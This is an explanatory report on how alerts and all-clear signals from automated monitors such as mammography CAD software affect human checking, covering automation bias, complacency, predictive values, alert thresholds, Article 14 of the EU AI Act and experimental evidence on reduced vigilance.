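# Designing alerts that make people check again: automated monitoring, human judgement and the all-clear signal

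## What monitoring alerts do and why a person is kept in the loop

A monitoring alert is a signal from an automated system to a person that something may be wrong. It may be a box drawn on a scan, an alarm beside a hospital bed or a red outline around part of a suitcase on an airport X-ray screen. Most of what these systems examine is ordinary, so they usually give no signal or signal that all is well. Because every such system makes mistakes, organisations usually keep a person "in the loop", which means that someone sees the system's output and can overrule it. But the signals also affect that person, who has often seen the system's answer before she starts checking for errors.

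In breast cancer screening, for example, a radiologist works through a list of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), almost all from healthy women. When the software has marked a small bright spot on one, she looks there first, enlarges the spot and compares it with the same woman's previous mammogram. The next examination is labelled "normal". She opens it too, but she has less reason to linger, and she may give only a second's attention to a faint distortion that she would have examined closely on an unlabelled image.

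Software of this kind is already used on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists in the German screening programme. The software predicted "normal" or "suspicious" when its confidence was high and otherwise made no prediction.

Such software is a *monitor*, an automated system that examines data or a live process and determines whether to call a person's attention to it. For medical images, the older name is computer-aided detection, or CAD. The mark on the bright spot is an *alert*. The label "normal" is an *all-clear*, an explicit signal that the monitor found nothing wrong; a green light on a machine is another. *Silence* is the absence of any signal, and its meaning depends on the system. Silence from a hospital bedside alarm ordinarily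 means that the readings are within limits. In PRAIM, the absence of a prediction meant that the software was not confident either way, but a hurried reader could still take it for an all-clear.

Even a false alert can change a reader's judgement. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery), once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI's mark was false, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the mark, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, the sizes of these shifts are imprecise, though the change among inexperienced readers is unlikely to be due to chance. An all-clear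 mainly affects how much a person checks. Experiments in several fields have found that people look less at the underlying information when a dependable system reports nothing wrong.

### Four outcomes and two responses

In each case there either is a problem or is not, and the monitor either gives an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The monitor gives an alert | The monitor gives no alert (silence or an all-clear) |
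|---|---|---|
| **A problem is present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No problem is present** | False alarm | Correct silence |

A monitor's *sensitivity* is the share of real problems that it flags. A radiologist can also miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, with or without software, so we need to specify whether a miss or false alarm is the monitor's or the radiologist's.

The person at the screen knows whether the monitor has given an alert, but has to work out whether there is a problem. *Compliance* means acting on an alert when the monitor gives one. *Reliance* means not checking or acting when it gives none. Both are sensible much of the time. In cancer screening, complying with a correct alert finds the cancer, while complying with a false alarm brings a healthy woman back for tests she did not need. Relying on the monitor's silence saves the time it was bought to save when there is no cancer,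 but leaves the cancer undetected when the monitor has missed one. How often each of these happens depends on the monitor's error rates and on how common the problem is.

A person can show high compliance and low reliance, or the reverse. A radiologist may follow up every mark the software makes and still search unmarked images as carefully as she would without it. She may also ignore marks she has learned to distrust, yet only skim the unmarked images.

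A person who goes along with a monitor when it is wrong makes one of two errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls it an error of omission when the person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and an error of commission when the person follows its incorrect directions. The paper's examples of omission include the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, but the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and gave no warning about it. The paper also recounts the British Post Office scandal, which fits the description of commission, although the software was an ordinary accounting system. Its users accepted its faulty output despite substantial evidence against it, which led to the wrongful prosecution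 of 736 sub-postmasters.

### Complacency and bias

An omission error can happen in two ways that look identical afterwards. Suppose the monitor labels a mammogram "normal" and the radiologist then misses the cancer on it. She may never have looked at that part of the image. This is *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system, or the data behind it, less than the task requires because the system seems to be working. Or she may have seen the distortion, wondered about it, and dismissed it because of the label. This is *automation bias*, which means giving an automated output more weight than the other available evidence supports. The two need different designs, because a radiologist who never looked needs her attention directed to the area, while one who looked and deferred to the label needs support for her own reading of what she saw.

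Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Kahn and colleagues include reduced vigilance under automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that psychologists understand the bias mainly as misplaced attention. A study with "automation bias" in its title may therefore have measured how much people looked, how much they deferred, or a mixture of the two.

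*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives an idea of how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence readers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller but still large drop. The experiment shows that readers can defer to a bad suggestion about an image in front of them. It is a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic, because there was no real AI product and 12 errors in 40 cases after a perfect start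 is an unusual pattern.

The word complacency entered the field from aviation incident reports. NASA began collecting these from pilots and air traffic controllers in 1976, and *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) covered the first three months. In the reporting system, "complacency" meant self-satisfaction that can lead to a lack of vigilance, when someone assumes without good grounds that the system is in a satisfactory state. The term has implied blame ever since, and investigators tend to apply it after something has gone wrong, which makes it easy to overuse. Checking a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one is reasonable, so a charge of complacency needs a separate standard for how much checking the task required.

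### Why people miss rare problems anyway

People miss rare things even when no software is involved. Wolfe and colleagues had observers search for a target and lowered its *prevalence*, the share of cases in which it was present, from 50% to 1%. The observers' miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as difficult to mitigate. Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Each image stays on the display until the reader moves on, so brief exposure does not explain the cancers she misses.

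Part of the explanation may be that a searcher who expects to find nothing demands stronger evidence before she reports something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect as a shift in this criterion. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the effect to drifting attention. Its participants were 60 members of the public, and its "low" prevalence was 10%, nearly thirty times the rate of cancer in screening, so the finding may not carry over to radiologists. Both mechanisms could well operate together. Either way, the unaided reader is not a fully reliable benchmark, and a monitor that works well makes her task harder in one respect, because real problems are even rarer among the images it passes without an alert.

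### What the human check is for

The person is there to catch the monitor's errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its processes, outputs or use create a risk. One of their examples is software that highlights suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. The risks include missed findings and unnecessary treatment, so a useful check has to work on both flagged and unflagged scans.

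A person can catch a monitor's misses only if her judgement is at least partly independent of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitor misses 10 of every 100 cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, she finds 8 of the 10 cancers the monitor missed, leaving 2 undetected. If she searches only where the monitor has placed a mark, all 10 go undetected. Real pairs usually fall somewhere between, because cancers that are hard for the software to detect are often hard for a person to see. The alert should still influence where she looks, since it would otherwise be pointless, but she should decide for herself whether cancer is present.

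Readers do not always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares AI with a human as the first of two readers, using a set of cases chosen to contain more cancers than ordinary screening would. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Second readers also dismissed a small number of the AI's correct findings. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI reading first (80.8% against 85.0%). At its chosen threshold, the software raised more false alarms than the human first reader, and the second readers did not correct enough of them to make up the difference.

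An effective overseer needs more than independence of mind. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a list of conditions from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that she also needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control of her own faculties (not being exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Time is also a constraint. In the paper's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Alerts are attractive because they promise to show the overseer where to spend her limited time. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no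 real power to prevent it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). These systems include those used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and those that form part of regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under paragraph 4(b), they must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

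Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this rule disproportionate. The word "separately" is the closest the article comes to requiring an independent judgement.

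Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first norm of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they doubt that awareness of the bias is enough. The duty to enable that awareness falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and time pressure, which also contribute to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will merely tell overseers that the bias exists, and they argue for reading the duty as a demand for measures that reduce the bias. They also warn that overseers who keep getting prompts from the system to doubt its outputs may start rejecting correct ones.

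These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets them to start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

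## What an alert and an all-clear are worth in numbers

Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 cases, 60 of which contain a real problem. Its sensitivity is 80%, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of problem-free cases on which it gives an alert, is 10%. These figures are invented, but 0.6% is only a little above the prevalence of cancer in breast screening.

| | Problem present | No problem | Total |
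|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 48 | 994 | 1,042 |
| **Silence or all-clear** | 12 | 8,946 | 8,958 |
| **Total** | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only 48 of the 1,042 alerts point to a real problem, so the *positive predictive value* (PPV) is 4.6%. The 10% false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free cases that trigger an alert, which is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. That share is 95%, because the 9,940 problem-free cases far outnumber the problems. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of silent cases that are free of problems, which here is 8,946 out of 8,958, or 99.9%.

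With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for prevalence, the formulas are:

PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

NPV = ((1 − f) × (1 − p)) / ((1 − f) × (1 − p) + (1 − s) × p)

*Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy* gives the same formulas in terms of *specificity*, which is 1 − f. It also gives the reciprocal of PPV as the number of alerts needed to get one true alert, which is about 22 in this example. Better sensitivity would barely help, since a monitor that caught all 60 problems with the same false-alarm rate would still have a PPV of only 5.7%.

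People calculate predictive values much more accurately from counts than from probabilities. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians worked through four diagnostic problems. They calculated the predictive value correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. Staff are therefore more likely to understand "about 1 alert in 22 is real" than a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate.

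Predictive values also depend on how common problems are where the monitor is used. In a test set where half the cases contain problems, the same monitor would have a PPV of 89% and an NPV of 82%, which would make its alerts look far more trustworthy than they are in use and its all-clears less trustworthy. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* therefore advises against taking predictive values directly from enriched test sets. It is better to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the test set, then apply the formulas using the prevalence in the population where the test will be used. That prevalence may be uncertain, a problem that *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* examines. PPV would be 2.4% if 30 of the 10,000 cases contained problems, and 6.8% if 90 did.

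### Why "99.9% of all-clears are correct" is weak evidence

A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of this monitor's all-clears are correct, but that figure is high because problems are rare. A monitor that never gave an alert would be right about 9,940 of the 10,000 cases, or 99.4%, without examining anything. One that caught only half the problems, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, would still have an NPV of 99.7%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that NPV rises as a disease becomes rarer, even though the test is no better.

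Comparing the risk before and after the all-clear is more useful. Before the monitor runs, a case has a 1 in 167 chance of containing a problem. After an all-clear, the chance is 12 in 8,958, or 1 in 747, so the risk is about 78% lower. An all-clear from the monitor that catches half the problems lowers the risk by 44%, and one from the monitor that never alerts leaves it unchanged. This relative reduction hardly changes with prevalence while problems remain rare (it is still 78% with 30 or 90 problems), so it is a fairer way to compare monitors.

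People seem to check less after silence when NPV is higher. Schuler found this in a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, but the result rests on 20 data points from two articles, and problems are usually much more common in such experiments than in screening. If people also rely on NPV when problems are rare, it is a poor guide to how much to check, because it is close to 100% for good and bad monitors alike.

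### The break-even condition

An alert helps only if it leads the person to find more problems, and she may find fewer of the problems that the monitor misses. This report's own calculation of when the gain outweighs the loss builds on a model in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003). The model separates a reader's misses on cancers that the software marked correctly from her misses on cancers that it did not.

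Call a problem "flagged" if the monitor gives an alert on it and "unflagged" if it does not. Working with no monitor, a person would miss a share *a* of the problems that the monitor would flag and a share *b* of the rest. With the monitor, her detection rate rises by *g* on flagged problems and falls by *l* on unflagged ones. As a share of all problems, her misses are:

Without the monitor: s × a + (1 − s) × b

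With the monitor: s × (a − g) + (1 − s) × (b + l)

The second total is smaller than the first only if:

**s × g > (1 − s) × l**

The software helps a reader detect more cancers overall only if her gain on the cancers it marks outweighs her loss on those it misses. Her unaided miss rates cancel out of this comparison. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a loss of 25 percentage points, the gain must exceed 0.2 × 25 / 0.8, or 6.25 points. The 25-point loss comes from an experiment by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Readers recalled 46% of unmarked cancers without the software and 21% with it, and showed no gain on correctly marked ones.

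The 10,000-case example breaks exactly even with these invented detection figures:

| Problems the person finds | Flagged (48) | Unflagged (12) | All (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | 41 | 6 | 47 |
| **With the monitor** | 44 | 3 | 47 |

She finds three more of the 48 flagged problems and three fewer of the 12 unflagged ones. A small percentage gain can offset a large percentage loss because there are four times as many flagged problems.

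However, the alerts can only help her find problems she would otherwise have missed. If she would have found 95% of the flagged problems anyway, she can gain at most 5 points, and a 25-point loss would leave her worse off however well she used the alerts. In practice, there is sometimes no gain at all. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of CAD, covering 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, that found no improvement in the radiologists' performance.

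Raising the monitor's average sensitivity can achieve very little. Strigini and colleagues give a numerical example in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult, and a reader using the software misses 18.9% of them overall. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers her miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers usually find those cancers even when the software does not mark them. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even with software that marked every cancer, she would still miss 16.6%, because she sometimes dismisses cancers it has marked.

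Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues conclude in *Computer Aided Detection* that designers should tune software to be most sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss. In the British trial data they analysed, the software usually marked the cancers that readers would have recalled anyway and failed to mark most of those they would have missed.

The condition treats *g* and *l* as fixed, but readers may become less attentive as a monitor improves, so that a higher *s* brings a larger *l*. Strigini and colleagues think this effect could be weak in screening, because the software's misses are too rare for readers to notice a change in their frequency. The condition also covers only misses, so a monitor could meet it while causing the person to raise many more false alarms.

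### Moving the alert threshold

Many monitors score each case and issue an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more problems but produces more false alerts. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains that changing a test's cut-off improves sensitivity at the expense of specificity, or the reverse.

The next table shows the example monitor at its original setting and at two others. The new settings are invented, but all three fit one standard signal-detection curve, so they could describe the same monitor with different thresholds. Checking time is based on an assumed two minutes per alert.

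| | High threshold | Original threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| **Alerts** | 334 | 1,042 | 2,042 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 10.8% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| **Problems the monitor misses** | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| **Risk after an all-clear** | 1 in 403 | 1 in 747 | 1 in 1,326 |
| **Time spent checking alerts** | 11 hours | 35 hours | 68 hours |
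| **Gain needed to offset a 25-point loss** | 16.7 points | 6.25 points | 2.8 points |

As the threshold falls, each extra problem flagged takes more checking time. Lowering it from the high setting to the original one flags 12 more problems but adds 708 alerts, or about two hours of checking per extra problem. Lowering it again to the low setting flags six more problems but adds another 1,000 alerts, or over five and a half hours per extra problem.

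In the bottom row, a gain of under 3 points would be enough to justify the low threshold, but only if the loss stays at 25 points. The loss could grow, because the all-clear is more reassuring and the person has twice as many alerts to get through. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe how false prompts take up time and attention, so that people may not finish their own search. Their performance can then suffer even on cases where the monitor is right. With enough false alerts, people may also start to ignore the true ones, which would reduce the gain.

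According to Alberdi and colleagues, one CAD product of the early 2000s had a reported sensitivity of about 90% but placed an average of 2.06 marks per case. They suggest that with so many marks, readers may learn more from an unmarked mammogram than from a marked one. Lowering the alert threshold to reduce misses may therefore also give readers more reason to trust the absence of an alert.

### When re-checking after silence is worth it

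At two minutes each, checking all 8,958 silent cases would take about 299 hours. If the person catches half of the problems the monitor missed, she will find six, or one for roughly every 1,500 checks (50 hours). Checking alerts for 50 hours would cover about 69 real problems. If she does not have time for everything, she should deal with the alerts first.

More generally, re-checking a silent case is worth it when:

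(risk after the all-clear) × (chance that she finds a problem the monitor missed) × (value of finding it) > (cost of a check)

Checking the silent cases takes her time and adds false alarms of her own. If she wrongly recalled 3% of the healthy women among them, she would call back 268 healthy women to find six cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much earlier detection improves the outcome, which differs between diseases. Few spell-checked documents justify 1,500 re-readings to find one more typing error.

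Her chance of finding what the monitor missed is often the hardest term to estimate. It may be much lower than her usual detection rate, because cases that are difficult for the software tend to be difficult for her too. If she could find only one in ten of the monitor's misses, finding each problem would take 250 hours rather than 50. Re-checking makes most sense when the person has information that the monitor lacks, such as a patient's symptoms or a change since an earlier scan.

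Some silent cases also carry much more risk than others. In a group with five times the average risk, 3% of cases have a problem. Among those that get an all-clear from the example monitor, 0.7% still have one, slightly more than the 0.6% risk of an average unmonitored case. If an average unmonitored case deserves a human check, so does a high-risk case with an all-clear, but a rule that sends every silent case straight through would skip that check.

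One simple policy is to tell people to ignore a tool's silence. Alberdi and colleagues consider this less than optimal, because when a good tool leaves no mark, that is evidence that there is no cancer. They also doubt that readers could follow this instruction, since their reactions to silence may be involuntary.

### What a deployer has to measure

To apply the break-even condition, a deployer needs the person's detection rate on real problems after an alert, after an all-clear and with no monitor. The unaided rate must cover the same two groups of problems, those the monitor would flag and those it would miss. A deployer can measure it by running the monitor with its output hidden while people work as usual.

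Comparing only her results after an alert with those after an all-clear would be misleading. Suppose she finds 90% of flagged problems and 40% of unflagged ones. The monitor may have made her careless, or the unflagged problems may be harder and she would have missed them anyway. To tell which, we need to know how often she finds problems in the same kinds of case without the monitor.

Average accuracy can completely hide the monitor's effect. In the break-even table, the person finds 47 of the 60 problems with or without the monitor, even though the monitor makes her half as likely to find the ones it doesn't flag. Accuracy across all 10,000 cases is even less sensitive, since three extra misses would lower it by only 0.03 percentage points.

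Something similar happened in the British trial, in which 50 readers each examined 180 mammograms with and without CAD. The original analysis found that CAD had no significant average effect on the share of cancers readers recalled. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data by the difficulty of the cancer and the skill of the reader. They estimated that CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating readers on the 15 harder ones. The reanalysis was exploratory, and they set the group boundaries after seeing the results, so the size of the drop among six readers is uncertain. The finding is still a reason to report results separately for different readers and kinds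 of case before averaging them.

The rate after an all-clear is the hardest to measure in ordinary use. The example has only 12 unflagged problems in 10,000 cases, so a 25-point fall in detection means three more missed problems, which could easily be chance. A deployer can pool results over several years, or use test cases on which the monitor's output is known to be wrong. Alberdi and colleagues suggest occasionally planting fictitious cases of this kind in the normal workload to remind readers that the software makes mistakes, though they acknowledge that this would be controversial. Planted cases could also help measure this rate, if the deployer weights the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. The unaided rates are easiest to collect before the monitor goes live.

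## How checking falls off when the system reports nothing wrong

In the break-even condition, *l* is the loss that occurs when a person working with a monitor finds fewer of the problems it does not flag than she would have found on her own. The usual explanation is that after the monitor has worked well for a long time, she looks at the underlying data less often, because her checks keep finding nothing and she has other work to do. When she does look, she may take in less of what is in front of her. Eventually the monitor misses a problem, and she misses it too.

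Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops that affect how much people check an automated system. In the first, each time the system is right, the person trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. If she skips a check when the system is right, nothing goes wrong, which encourages her to skip the next one. In the second, she notices a failure, trusts the system less and checks more. Manzey and colleagues expected the second effect to be much stronger, but a very reliable system seldom triggers it because it seldom fails.

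The evidence for the four steps is uneven, and some of the best-known experiments measured only the last one.

### Fewer looks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence in 1993, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In a simple flight simulation, participants steered while also managing the fuel and monitoring an automated system that was supposed to correct faults in the engine readings. When the system failed to correct a fault, the participant had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for those whose system varied.

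When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other two tasks, participants caught failures very well whether reliability was constant or not. Participants with all three tasks had therefore moved their attention to the ones that seemed to need it more, and reliability by itself had not dulled it. The comparison with a radiologist's work is loose because she reads one image at a time, although a long queue of unread images also competes for her time.

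Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested what happens when an aid fails to announce an event. Eighty students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, half of them with an aid that announced events needing a response. They knew that the aid was very reliable but imperfect and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these, against 97% for students who had only the gauges. Because the unaided students caught nearly all of them, an aid could have improved responses to events of this kind only slightly, but could have made them much worse.

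Neither experiment recorded what people looked at, so a missed event could mean that the participant never looked at the gauge, looked without taking in the reading, or took it in and trusted the aid anyway.

### Looks without attention

Manzey and colleagues could tell some of these apart because their simulation hid each reading until a participant clicked on it, and logged every click. Participants supervised a spacecraft's life-support system, and each click showed a tank level or flow rate for ten seconds. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on, and the participant had to identify which of nine possible malfunctions was responsible and order the right repair.

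In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and then worked through five 40-minute blocks. One group of 14 diagnosed every fault unaided. In the middle three blocks, three other groups of 14 had an automated aid that named the cause of each fault. One version of the aid did only this, a second also listed what to do, and a third carried out the repair once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis. The aid was right 18 times in a row, then gave a wrong diagnosis that the readings clearly contradicted.

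Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. The version of the aid made no significant difference.

The click logs only partly support the idea that people had stopped looking. For each fault, the researchers had identified the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis and others that were useful but optional. Over the three blocks, students opened fewer of the optional readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues consider this a sensible way to save effort. Checking fell short mainly where it was laborious. To confirm a diagnosis for the most complex faults, students had to intervene in the system and see how it responded, and those whose aid did the repairs for them tended to skip this step.

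Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings failed to fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved through the readings at the same pace as when the aid had been right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking at. They also cite a flight-simulator study by Sarter and colleagues in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong.

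From the timing, the team could not rule out that some students had noticed the contradiction and quickly decided to trust the aid. They therefore ran a second experiment with 88 students, also reported in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*. This time the simulation stopped as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and she filled in a questionnaire on which readings she had checked and what they had shown.

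Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had just looked at; three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Among the 77 who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

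The breakdown comes from 11 people, and memory is an imperfect guide to attention. A student who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember the reading as one that fits it. Still, the result adds a case between the two described earlier, the radiologist who never looks at the distortion and the one who sees it but dismisses it because of the label. A third radiologist could look directly at the distortion and not register it. Click logs or a ticked box marked "I have reviewed this image" would show her check as complete.

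These experiments also differ from cases where the system reports nothing wrong, because an alarm had already alerted the students to a problem and the aid was wrong about its cause. When a monitor misses a problem, no alarm prompts the person to look, so failures to look at all are probably more common than they were here.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants in a process-control simulation got used to a perfect aid over several trials. One group then lost the aid, while another got wrong advice from it. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

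A monitor that stays silent about a cancer can do harm because the screen looks just as it does for a healthy woman. When an aid disappears, by contrast, the person using it can see that she is on her own. Silence about a cancer is therefore close to wrong advice, and an explicit "normal" label would be closer still. Wickens and colleagues note that earlier research on alerting systems, as opposed to decision aids, had found false alarms more troublesome than misses, so which error does more harm may depend on the kind of tool.

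### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which supplied the 25-point loss in the break-even example, comes closer to real monitoring work. The British trial of computer-aided detection had included only about 16 cancers that the software missed, too few to show how readers behave in such cases, so the team assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, from the manufacturer's archive. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong area on 11, and placed no marks on 9.

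Twenty readers from the trial examined the set with the software's marks. The researchers did not tell them that the software would do much worse than before, and kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the trial so that the change would not be obvious. They told the readers to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the marks.

The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when readers had used the software in the trial. The cases might simply have been very hard, so the team ran an unplanned second study in which 19 other readers examined the same films without the software.

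| Share of correct decisions | With the software (20 readers) | Without it (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers marked correctly (10)** | 81% | 90% |
| **Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11)** | 53% | 66% |
| **Cancers left unmarked (9)** | 21% | 46% |
| **Normal cases with marks (12)** | 92% | 87% |
| **Normal cases without marks (18)** | 94% | 88% |

The gaps on unmarked cancers, wrongly marked cancers and unmarked normal cases were statistically significant, but the other two were not. Seven of the nine unmarked cancers were each missed by at least 18 of the 20 readers who had the software. Two of these cancers were recalled by none of the 20, while six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other.

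Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers re-examined the films knowing where each cancer was, and the team used their ratings to class six cancers as probably undetectable by mammography. With those six removed, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without. The gap shrank from 25 points to 21 but remained highly significant.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The groups may therefore have differed in skill, although the most visible difference should have favoured the group with the software, where 12 of the 20 readers were radiologists, against six of the 19 without it. The sample was also very small, with only nine unmarked cancers. That is enough to show an effect in this set,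 but the size of the effect could easily be different with another nine.

Readers with the software were also less willing to recall anyone. On normal cases without marks, they wrongly recalled 6% of women, while unaided readers recalled 12%. If that difference arose only because they demanded more evidence before recalling a woman, their recall of unmarked cancers would have fallen from 46% to about 32% under the standard signal-detection model. It fell to 21%, which suggests that they were also worse at telling cancers from normal tissue when there were no marks. The estimate is rough because it pools different readers and cases.

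Those two components match the two explanations Alberdi and colleagues offer. Some readers may have paid less attention to unmarked films and stopped searching too early, which would make them worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. Others may have found an abnormality, seen that the software had not marked it and decided that it was harmless, which amounts to demanding more evidence. The software was designed only to point out places to examine, but readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as an opinion about what they had found.

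That habit, which led readers to send some women with cancer home, may also have spared healthy women further tests. In the original trial, when readers were unsure about a normal case without the software, they tended to move towards "no recall", the correct decision, when they read the same case with it.

### When checking less is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, object to inferring complacency from missed failures. An operator with many displays cannot watch them all at once, so she has to sample them, and she should check a reliable one less often than an unreliable one. Even if she samples perfectly, she will miss things that happen between looks. For example, if a fault is visible on a gauge for one minute and the best interval between glances at that gauge, given her other displays, is ten minutes, she will miss nine faults in ten.

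To show complacency, a researcher must therefore work out how often the operator should look, then show that she looks less often. Moray and Inagaki call sampling that meets this standard "eutactic". Parasuraman and colleagues had no such standard. They showed that people miss more failures of a steady system, which we would expect from both sensible and careless operators.

The Berlin experiments partly responded to this objection. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey introduced the list of necessary readings in 2008, and Manzey and colleagues used it as their standard in the later work. By that measure, complacency was real but modest. In the first experiment, only seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked too little.

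However, the list shows only what a person needs in order to verify a diagnosis completely. Whether every diagnosis deserves complete verification depends on how much work checks take and how much harm errors do. The experimenters told students to check each one, but an employer has to decide whether to require that, using something like the re-checking condition given earlier.

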